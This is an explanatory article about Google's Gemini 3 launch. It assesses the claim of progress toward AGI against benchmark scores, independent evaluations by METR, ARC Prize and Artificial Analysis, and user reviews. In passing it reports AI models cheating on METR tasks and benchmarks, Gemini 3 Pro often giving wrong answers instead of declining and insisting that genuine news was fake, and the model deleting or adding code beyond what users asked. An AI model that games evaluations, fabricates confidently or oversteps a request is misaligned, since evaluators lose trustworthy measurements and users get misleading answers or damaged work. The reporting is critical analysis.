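# Google's claim that Gemini 3 was a big step toward AGI

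## What did Google claim when it launched Gemini 3?

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first of its Gemini 3 family of AI models, in preview on 18 November 2025. Two Google executives described the release as "another big step on the path toward AGI". One of them, Demis Hassabis, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Others use less demanding definitions. Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* (2024) briefly defines AGI as AI that can match or surpass human capabilities. The executives presented Gemini 3 as progress towards AGI, and nobody at Google described the model itself as AGI.

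The Gemini models come from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind, then a start-up, in 2014 and later merged it with an in-house research group, Google Brain, as part of the effort that produced Gemini. The series began in December 2023 with *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). A year later, *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) presented the second generation as a model for an "agentic era", in which AI systems carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the direct predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro, followed in 2025.

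Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, recalled the backlash over inaccurate images from the first Gemini and over AI summaries in Google Search that told users to eat glue and rocks. Google put Gemini 3 into Search on the first day. Cai, who covered the launch for Reuters, reported that earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach the company's most heavily used products.

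Three executives spoke for Google about the model that week. Sundar Pichai was chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was chief executive of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu was Google DeepMind's chief technology officer and also Google's chief AI architect. In the second role, he was responsible for getting the models into Google's products. He had founded DeepMind's deep learning team, according to Google's short profile *Koray Kavukcuoglu*.

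### The wording of the launch post

The launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), has two parts. The first is a note from Pichai alone. He began with user numbers (650 million people a month for the Gemini app, two billion for the AI summaries in Search). He then wrote that the first generation of Gemini brought the ability to handle several kinds of media and long inputs, the second brought reasoning and the beginnings of agents, and the third combines these abilities. He called Gemini 3 "our most intelligent model" and promised further work on "intelligence, agents, and personalization", but did not mention AGI.

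The AGI sentence opens the second part, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu signed on behalf of the Gemini team. They did not define AGI there, give a date for it or measure how large the step was, and they did not return to the subject. The term appears only once more in the text, in the name of ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). The word "another" places Gemini 3 in a series of steps, so the sentence reads as a report of continued progress rather than a claim to a break with what came before.

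Hassabis had been clearer about what the path to AGI involved at the previous launch, in December 2024. He told Axios then that systems able to act semi-autonomously were an important intermediate step, because AGI would need to "reason, break down problems and carry out actions in the world". On that view, a model that plans better and uses software tools more dependably is progress towards AGI. The post's promises about coding and agents are therefore the closest thing in it to an argument for its opening sentence.

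In the next sentence, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called Gemini 3 "the best model in the world for multimodal understanding", that is, for interpreting text, images, audio and video together. For coding, they wrote only that it was "our most powerful agentic and vibe coding model yet", which compares it with Google's own earlier models and would be true even if a rival's model were better. They were similarly careful further down, where they compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, and did not write that the new model led the field.

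To support the claim, Google cited results on twelve benchmarks and leaderboards, and wrote that the new model "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark". Several of the highest scores came from Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation to reason before it answers. Customers could not use Deep Think on launch day. Google had given it to safety testers first and promised it within weeks to subscribers of AI Ultra, a plan that cost $249.99 a month.

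### What Google promised for coding and agents

Google repeatedly used the terms "agentic coding" and "vibe coding" in its launch material. In agentic coding, the model plans, writes, runs and checks code over many steps with little human input. In vibe coding, a person describes the software they want in ordinary language and the model writes the code.

Google made its boldest claims about vibe coding. *Start building with Gemini 3*, its post for developers, said that with Gemini 3 Pro "natural language is the only syntax you need", and that a single prompt could turn a rough idea into a working interactive app. Its examples were a retro game, a web page made from unstructured voice notes and an app made from a sketch on a napkin. Osmani's *What's New in Gemini 3.0*, an account from the Google side, was a little more measured. He wrote that the model, when asked for a dashboard with a live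 data panel and a chart editor, would "often" produce a working page in one go, sometimes with basic tests, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had usually needed several rounds and a lot of steering.

Google released Antigravity, a new desktop application for agentic coding, in which programmers can edit code themselves or hand whole tasks to AI agents. In *Build with Google Antigravity*, Google (2025) described a typical task in which an agent writes the code for a new feature in the editor, starts the application from the terminal (a text window for typing commands), and tests the feature in a browser, all without a person stepping in. A separate screen, the Manager, lets the programmer run several agents at once on different projects. The agents produce what Google calls Artifacts, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, so that people don't have to read long logs. The programmer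 can comment on these while the agent keeps working. At the press briefing, executives used a flight-tracking web app as their example, according to Bloomberg's *Google launches new Gemini AI model with interactive answers* (2025).

In the launch post, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Antigravity turns AI assistance "from a tool in a developer's toolkit into an active partner". The platform was free for individuals during its preview. It also ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so programmers' use of Antigravity doesn't necessarily show that they preferred Gemini 3. The developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, at first thought it was another copy of an existing AI code editor, but on a closer look found it "a fair bit more interesting than that" and singled out the dashboard for managing agents.

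Google's promise to everyone else was Gemini Agent, a feature of the Gemini app. Google said in its launch post that the model could handle multi-step errands "from start to finish", such as booking local services or organising an inbox. Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* describes more modest abilities. If a user asks it to organise an inbox, the agent sorts out what needs doing and drafts replies for the user to approve. If a user asks for a mid-size SUV for a trip at under $80 a day, it looks up the flight details in their email, compares rentals within the budget and prepares the booking. It is designed to ask before it buys anything or sends a message. Google called the feature "our next step toward a true generalist agent", but labelled it experimental and offered it on launch day only to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States.

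### What the three men added in interviews

In *Demis Hassabis on Gemini 3, Google Antigravity, Medical-grade AI, and more*, technology podcast host Rowan Cheung asked Hassabis to explain in one sentence why the launch mattered. Hassabis answered that it "continues the progression" of the previous two years. This is a more modest description than the one he had signed, and the term AGI does not come up in the conversation. He put the most emphasis on reliable tool calling, the model's ability to use other software such as a search engine. He presented Antigravity as a product for professional programmers and vibe coding as something "more for the amateur coder", and he thought the productivity gains inside Google were impressive but still at an early stage. He described the larger aim as a "universal assistant", a future version of Gemini that would work across a person's devices and eventually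 call on any tool. He was openly cautious about medicine, saying that Gemini 3 was going in the right direction but that an assistant for doctors would need to be considerably more reliable.

At the press briefing, Kavukcuoglu stayed close to the launch post, calling Gemini 3 Google's most intelligent model and stressing how fast it was reaching users. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* for the news site Semafor, that Google tested its models heavily inside and outside the company, but that "there's nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users testing something".

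He took this much further on *Release Notes*, Google's own podcast, a few days after the launch. Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025) carries the interview in a machine-assisted translation, so the wording is approximate. He said that benchmarks never fully match progress, because a benchmark tests whatever seemed hard when someone wrote it. He preferred to measure progress by whether scientists, students, lawyers and engineers get more out of the model across many kinds of work. He also argued that Google would have to build AGI through its products, since contact with users shows where a model falls short. He thought AGI was still far off and that nobody had a fixed formula for reaching it, and he expected the underlying design of the models to be different in twenty years. He reckoned that Gemini 3 already met the needs of 90 to 95 per cent of developers, but said it still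 had to improve at writing, coding and the behaviour of agents. In a later interview with the Financial Times, which Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities* summarised, he repeated that the industry had no recipe for AGI.

Of the three, Pichai was the most guarded about what AI could already do. In an interview for BBC's *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*, published on launch day, he said that the best current AI was "prone to some errors" and that people should use it alongside other sources. He also predicted in the interview that within twelve months AI would be able to perform complex tasks and act as an agent on a user's behalf, although work remained "to unlock those capabilities" (reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in *Google's Sundar Pichai says the job of CEO is one of the*).

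Pichai was warmer about vibe coding when he appeared on *Release Notes* himself. In the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *How did Google achieve "AI counterattack"?* (2025), he compared it to the arrival of blogs and YouTube, which let many more people become writers and film-makers. He gave the example of a non-programmer on Google's communications team who had used Gemini 3 to make an animated page for teaching their son Spanish verbs. He also gave a caveat missing from the launch post, that his own experiments did not involve large codebases, where everything has to be correct and secure. He thought the people who work on those were the ones to ask.

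### Which of the claims could anyone check?

Outsiders could test some of the claims on launch day, because they had access to Gemini 3 Pro and could run the same benchmarks. One was that it beat its predecessor on every major benchmark. Another was that it was the "best model in the world for multimodal understanding", at least if that meant the highest scores on the two benchmarks Google cited, MMMU-Pro for images and Video-MMMU for video. Benchmark scores can disprove a stated lead even though they can't show that a model is best at every task involving pictures or video. Outsiders had less evidence about Deep Think, although the organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 had verified its score on that benchmark.

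Other claims could only be tested over time. Whether Antigravity's agents became "an active partner" depends on how much work programmers gave them over the following months, how often the programmers had to redo it, and whether they kept using the product. Neither a flight-tracker demonstration nor a benchmark score can settle that. The same is true of Gemini Agent, which very few people could try at first. Pichai's forecast about agents is easier to check because it had a deadline of November 2026, though people could still disagree about what counts as "complex".

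There was no agreed test for the claim about AGI, either at launch or later. People disagree about what the term covers, and even Hassabis's demanding definition has no accepted scale for partial progress, so there is no agreed way to tell whether a step is big. Kavukcuoglu's view that nobody knows how to reach AGI makes this even harder to judge. Their other statements suggest two indirect checks. One is Kavukcuoglu's preferred measure, how people use the model in real work. The other is whether the model gained abilities that Hassabis considers necessary for AGI. According to StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he said in 2026 that continual learning (continuing to learn after training ends), long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory remained unsolved. The launch post offered evidence on at most one of these, long-term reasoning, from a simulation in which Gemini 3 Pro ran a vending-machine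 business for a year.

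## Did the test results support the claims?

The scores available on launch day supported most of Google's claims. On its product page, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on twenty benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all twenty, usually by a wide margin, although the gain was only about two points on two multilingual tests. It beat both competitors' models on nineteen.

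Google chose the tests and the rival models, and at least once its choice made Gemini 3's lead look larger. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the next best score Google listed was GPT-5.1's 26.5%. But Fortune (2025) gave the previous record as 31.64%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which Google's comparison did not include. The table below uses the higher figure.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best rival |
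|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Write answers that people prefer in blind votes | 1501 Elo | not given | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions without tools | 37.5% | 21.6% | GPT-5 Pro, 31.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.9% | 86.4% | GPT-5.1, 88.1% |
| MathArena Apex | Solve very hard contest mathematics | 23.4% | 0.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.6% |
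| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 31.1% (Deep Think: 45.1%) | 4.9% | GPT-5.1, 17.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | 76.2% | 59.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal | 54.2% | 32.6% | GPT-5.1, 47.6% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending-machine business for a year | $5,478 | $574 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3,839 |

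The LMArena figure is based on votes by visitors to the site. They type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer, which may not be the correct one. The site turns the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful. If one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 10-point lead gives just over 51%, a 50-point lead about 57% and a 100-point lead about 64%. A model can therefore top the ranking and still lose nearly half of its contests with the runner-up.

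### Coding was the exception

Both rivals in Google's own comparison scored higher than Gemini 3 on SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% and GPT-5.1 at 76.3%, which is why the launch post worded its claim about the test carefully. The test has 500 problems, so Sonnet's lead amounts to five of them and GPT-5.1's to less than one, a tie for practical purposes. In his account of the launch, Osmani acknowledged that the model was roughly level with its competitors on the more traditional coding benchmarks.

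Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, well ahead of GPT-5.1 but behind OpenAI's specialised programming version, GPT-5.1-Codex, which had 57.8% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Google did not call its score the best in the launch post. The results supported Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro was its own best coding model yet, since it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 and 22 points on the two tests, but they would not have supported a claim that it was the best in the world.

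### The ARC-AGI-2 result

Of the launch scores, those on ARC-AGI-2 were the most relevant to AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. The human score of 100% is therefore for the testers as a group, and a typical person might score lower.

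Gemini 3 Pro was better and cheaper than the next-best model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* put its cost at $0.81 per puzzle, against $1.17 for GPT-5.1, which solved little more than half as many. Deep Think scored another 14 percentage points but cost $77 per puzzle, about 95 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, according to TBPN Digest (2025). A note on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, estimated the Deep Think cost from Gemini 3 Pro's prices and planned to test the model again after its release.

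The extra money went on longer reasoning, as ARC Prize (2025) showed in its review of the year. On one puzzle that both versions solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) for its reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to try an idea, check it and start again, but Deep Think evidently also used many tokens on puzzles that did not need them.

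ARC Prize also found a reason to discount the scores somewhat. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. The official test puzzles were kept private, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers, but practice on similar public puzzles could still have helped. ARC Prize could not tell whether Google had trained on this material deliberately or how much it had raised the score, and it suspected that the problem affected ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 more widely. Some of the jump from 4.9% to 31.1% may therefore reflect familiarity with the format.

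The score also depends on the software around the model. The company Poetiq built a program that made Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. ARC Prize verified that this raised the score from 31% to 54%, at about $31 per puzzle, without changing the underlying model.

### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) ranked the model first on the company's Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, with 73 points, three more than GPT-5.1. Google had never led the index before. The model came first on five of the ten tests: science questions, general knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam and two kinds of coding. It came second on two tests of agents, including a harder version of Terminal-Bench. The company measured its score on Humanity's Last Exam at 37%, almost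 exactly Google's own figure.

Artificial Analysis also found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than any other model on MMMU-Pro. This supports Google's claim to have the best model for multimodal understanding, at least for still images. For video, the support comes from Google's own measurements, in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.6% on Video-MMMU and GPT-5.1 scored 80.4%.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, took longer and found no such lead. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers run each model on a collection of mostly software tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against human working time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times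 faster than people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

In February 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released a day after Gemini 3 Pro, had the same horizon. GPT-5, from August 2025, was close behind at 3 hours 34 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six days after Gemini 3 Pro, reached 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about three to twelve hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 6 hours 34 minutes. After correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026, METR lowered its figures for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to about 4.9 and 5.9 hours.

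These intervals are wide because the collection has only about 230 tasks, few of them long. METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes its results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is a range of about two to eight hours, so METR's results can't establish that it was worse than Opus 4.5. They show Google's own progress fairly clearly, because METR had put Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 40 minutes on an older set of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. The increase from 40 minutes to four hours falls in the steeper range, so it is a larger improvement than the same multiple would be among short tasks.

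A 50% success rate is not much use to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. METR also publishes the task length at which it expects a model to succeed 80% of the time, and for Gemini 3 Pro that was only 43 minutes.

### "A high-degree of reliability"

In its launch post, Google cited Gemini 3 Pro's score on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and then said the model could solve complex problems "with a high-degree of reliability". The model scored 72.1%, about twice GPT-5.1's 34.9%, but failed to give the right answer to more than a quarter of the questions.

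AA-Omniscience, another test published that week, separates two things that SimpleQA's headline score combines: how often a model answers correctly, and how often it declines instead of giving a wrong answer. The test, from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, and the result is scaled to run from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro came first of 40 models with an index of 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than the previous best. Its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

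The 88% rate covers only the questions Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly, and it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, the model got about 53 right, answered about 41 wrong (88% of the remaining 47), and declined about 6. Subtracting the 41 wrong answers from the 53 right ones gives 12, which matches the published index of 13 apart from rounding.

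Claude 4.1 Opus, the previous leader, answered 36% of the questions correctly and had an index of 4.8, so it must have got about 31% wrong and declined about 33%. When Claude did answer, it was right about 54% of the time, compared with about 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, so an answer from Gemini was no less trustworthy. But Gemini hardly ever declined a question it couldn't answer correctly. It gave many more correct answers than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but had the same hallucination rate. "High-degree of reliability" was a poor description of such a model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) itself listed hallucinations as a known limitation.

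Google made real progress on hallucinations with the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell 38 percentage points, to about 50%. With accuracy unchanged, that would reduce the 41 wrong answers to about 24 and raise the index to nearly 30. In the outlet's own fact-checking test, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro had.

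### How long did the lead last?

Gemini 3 Pro's lead lasted less than a week on some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro but behind Deep Think, and ARC Prize put its cost at $2.20 per puzzle. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro stayed slightly ahead of it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.2 scored 54.0%, according to Claw Times.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Intelligence Index by February 2026, but Google then retook first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new version also improved on most of the launch scores, reaching 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The biggest change was on ARC-AGI-2, where *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives a score of 77.1% at $0.96 per puzzle. The score three months earlier was 31.1%, which was remarkable at the time. The Decoder noted that Gemini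 3.1 Pro still trailed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on realistic agent tasks.

As of late 2026, most of the launch tests are no longer much use for comparing the best models. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 uses a different selection of tests, including a new version of Terminal-Bench that adjusts scores for cheating. ARC Prize has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must explore and adapt to an unfamiliar interactive environment. Of the eight tests in the table above, Google still reports only Vending-Bench 2 in its original form. Gemini 4 Carbon ended its simulated year with $16,484, three times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is far newer than Gemini 3 Pro but ended with slightly less, $5,422.

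According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI took second place on the Intelligence Index in November 2026 with GPT-6.2. Artificial Analysis also found Google's new Gemini 4 Neon slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's page lists a score of 61 for Neon, but that score comes from a later version of the index than Gemini 3 Pro's 73, so the two can't be compared.

METR has run into the same difficulty. In spring 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated on so many tasks that its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR now regards neither figure as a robust measurement. The full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities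 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What can such scores show about generality?

The best evidence for a general improvement is that Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor at tasks as different as contest mathematics, reading charts, operating software, recalling facts and running a simulated business. Google could have raised one or two of those scores by training for the test, but that is a less likely explanation for gains on twenty tests, especially since an outside company reproduced some of them.

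Still, nearly all of these tests use self-contained tasks with answers a computer can check. ARC Prize argued in December 2025 that AI could reliably automate work when the model had enough knowledge of the field and could get feedback on whether its attempts were right. A collection of benchmarks that mostly meet those conditions will make a model look more general than it is. METR similarly warns that its own tasks are tidier than ordinary jobs. It found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the result.

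Gemini 3 Pro's scores could also drop sharply on harder versions of a test. According to the model card, in Google's safety testing it solved 11 of the 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. On a test of finding details in long documents, it scored 77% with inputs of about 128,000 tokens and 26.3% with a million, the longest input it accepts.

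A high average also did not predict performance on long tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and used it to estimate METR's time horizons before METR tested the models. Aigazine reported estimates of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. In METR's tests, Gemini 3 Pro had the shortest horizon of the three. METR's intervals are wide, so the order could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to treat an overall ranking as a measure of how well a model will do long tasks.

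Even much stronger models have kept this uneven profile. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) described two tasks from METR's November 2026 update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

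Benchmarks are better at ruling out general intelligence than at establishing it. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, has proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, one simple puzzle that a model can't solve is enough to show that something is missing, while a perfect score leaves open whether someone could devise another puzzle that the model would fail. ARC Prize applied the standard a few weeks after the Gemini 3 launch and answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AGI had arrived.

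## How was Gemini 3 received, and did its coding agents catch on?

Gemini 3 Pro got very good reviews, mostly as a product. People compared it with ChatGPT or Claude and said whether they would switch. Rival companies were more concerned with whether Google had overtaken OpenAI. Few people discussed the claim about AGI.

### The first reviews

The best-known person to announce a switch to Gemini 3 was Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Five days after the launch, he wrote on X that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years and that, after two hours with Gemini 3, he was "not going back". Two hours is long enough to notice that a model is fast and fluent, but too short to find out how often it makes things up. Smith (2025), in *‘I’m not going back’*, noted that Salesforce had expanded its partnership with OpenAI only a month before Benioff's post.

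Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3 a day early. He thought it had "very solid daily driver potential", meaning it could be someone's main model. But he advised people to be careful with public benchmarks, because companies are under pressure to train for them. He suggested talking to the model and waiting for results from private tests.

Karpathy's own test produced the most widely shared story of the launch. The model kept telling him that it was not yet 2025, and that the news articles and pictures he offered as proof were AI-generated fakes. When he realised he had forgotten to switch on its search tool and did so, the model accepted that it was 2025 and said it had "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint from TechCrunch. He also suspected that he had been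 using an early version with out-of-date instructions. The set-up was therefore partly to blame, but the behaviour also fits the model's high hallucination rate.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, collected dozens of such reactions for his AI newsletter. He made Gemini 3 Pro his default model for most work outside coding and thought it was the model most likely to give the right answer. But he called hallucinations its central problem and said he had seen far fewer complaints about them with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

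One of the more careful reports he quoted came from Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises research papers. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95% of Elicit's test questions correctly, against 90% for the company's existing system. But 6% of the time it wrongly reported that the answer was not in a paper, a mistake the existing system did not make. When asked about hydrocortisone for septic shock, on which two major trials disagree, it mentioned both trials but did not explain why their results differed. Elicit concluded that the model left out too much detail for the sake of a neat story, which is a serious fault in a systematic review.

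Professionals who spoke to The Verge were similarly impressed but cautious. Field reported in *‘Holy shit’* that Thomson Reuters had tested the model on long legal and tax documents and found it a significant improvement on Gemini 2.5. The head of Cognita, a radiology start-up, said the model had trouble identifying subtle rib fractures and rare conditions on chest X-rays. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called it a great model but said it did not follow instructions precisely. Most of the people Field interviewed planned to keep using Claude for coding.

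### OpenAI's "code red"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly congratulated Google and said Gemini 3 looked like "a great model". But in a memo to staff, he warned that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and said he expected the mood to be rough for a while, according to The Decoder, which cited an article in The Information.

Reports disagree about when Altman sent the memo. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) put it in the last week of November, but Smith had already quoted it on 25 November and said Altman wrote it before the launch. The earlier date is more likely. If it is right, Altman was reacting to what he had heard about Google's progress, not to the reviews.

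Palazzolo suggested in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that Altman might be especially worried about how Google had achieved its results. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Many people in the industry thought that expanding this stage was bringing diminishing gains. Oriol Vinyals, one of Google DeepMind's research leaders, wrote at the launch that improved pretraining had helped make the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

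On 1 December, Altman sent a second memo that declared a "code red" and moved staff onto improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the order with its own sources and reported that he had told staff to put off other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. Altman also promised that within about a week OpenAI would release a new reasoning model that had beaten Gemini 3 in its internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025) reported the chief operating officer's more cheerful view of the order.

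Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT still had far more users. OpenAI reported 800 million a week, more than the Gemini app had in a month.

The memos are good evidence that Google had become a serious competitor, but they provide little evidence about progress toward AGI. Altman was trying to keep ChatGPT's users and revenue, and was willing to delay work on agents, the area where Google claimed some of its most important progress.

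### What did people say about AGI?

In *Hot take on Google's Gemini 3*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called Gemini 3 a great model by the standards of its kind. He said that OpenAI had squandered its lead and that Google had caught up. But he wrote that Gemini 3 was "certainly not AGI", because it still hallucinated and was poor at visual and physical reasoning. He concluded that making models bigger was not leading to AGI.

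The faults he listed were real, and they show that Gemini 3 was not AGI. But Google had not said it was, and a model can keep an old fault while getting much better at other things. These faults are not enough to support his conclusion about bigger models, which depends on whether the remaining faults shrink with each new model.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has worked on a formal definition of AGI, was more positive. He called Gemini 3 "the largest leap in a long time", based on a new leaderboard from his organisation. But he noted that the model still failed at counting fingers and following arrows between stick figures, which he took as a sign that it could not scan a picture systematically. Of the early reactions, his comes closest to independent support for Google's claim about AGI, although it too rests on benchmarks.

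Other commentary linked the model to AGI without much argument. Sullivan's Fast Company round-up, *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro*, suggested that it could be a milestone towards human-level intelligence. The testers he quoted mostly discussed debugging, writing style and command-line tools, and one complained that Google had tuned the model for benchmarks. Another Fast Company review, excerpted in Briefly's *I loved Google's new Gemini AI-except when it gaslit me*, mentioned both the AGI claim and the reviewer's own trouble with the model's unreliability.

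### Programmers' first impressions

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote on launch day that he was debating statistical methods with an agent that had built its own research environment. He said the agent still needed a manager to guide and check it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He expected people to spend less time correcting AI's mistakes and more time directing its work.

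Early testers broadly confirmed Google's claims about vibe coding, at least for small projects. Every's *Vibe Check* (2025), based on a day of testing, found the model fast, reliable, and particularly good at user interfaces and at turning rough prompts into small apps. It also found that the model sometimes did more than the user had asked and struggled with complicated logic. Ball was more enthusiastic in *Joy and Curiosity 63*, writing that Amp, the coding tool he works on, had switched to Gemini 3 Pro, which he considered the best model he had used for agents.

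Results on large, existing programs were much more mixed. One programmer quoted by Mowshowitz said that Gemini 3 had used ten million tokens without fixing a bug that Claude fixed in two attempts. Another found it excellent for starting something from scratch but weak on big codebases. Pichai had been careful not to make promises about that kind of work. A user on Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade*, described asking two models to delete one section of a file and leave a similar one alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro did it the first time, but Gemini 3 Pro deleted both sections five times in a row.

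Such stories can't show how common the failures were, and people who are happy with a tool have less reason to post on a support forum. But they do help explain why a programmer might keep using an older or lower-ranked model, since one unwanted deletion can waste more time than a coding agent saves.

### Antigravity's first year

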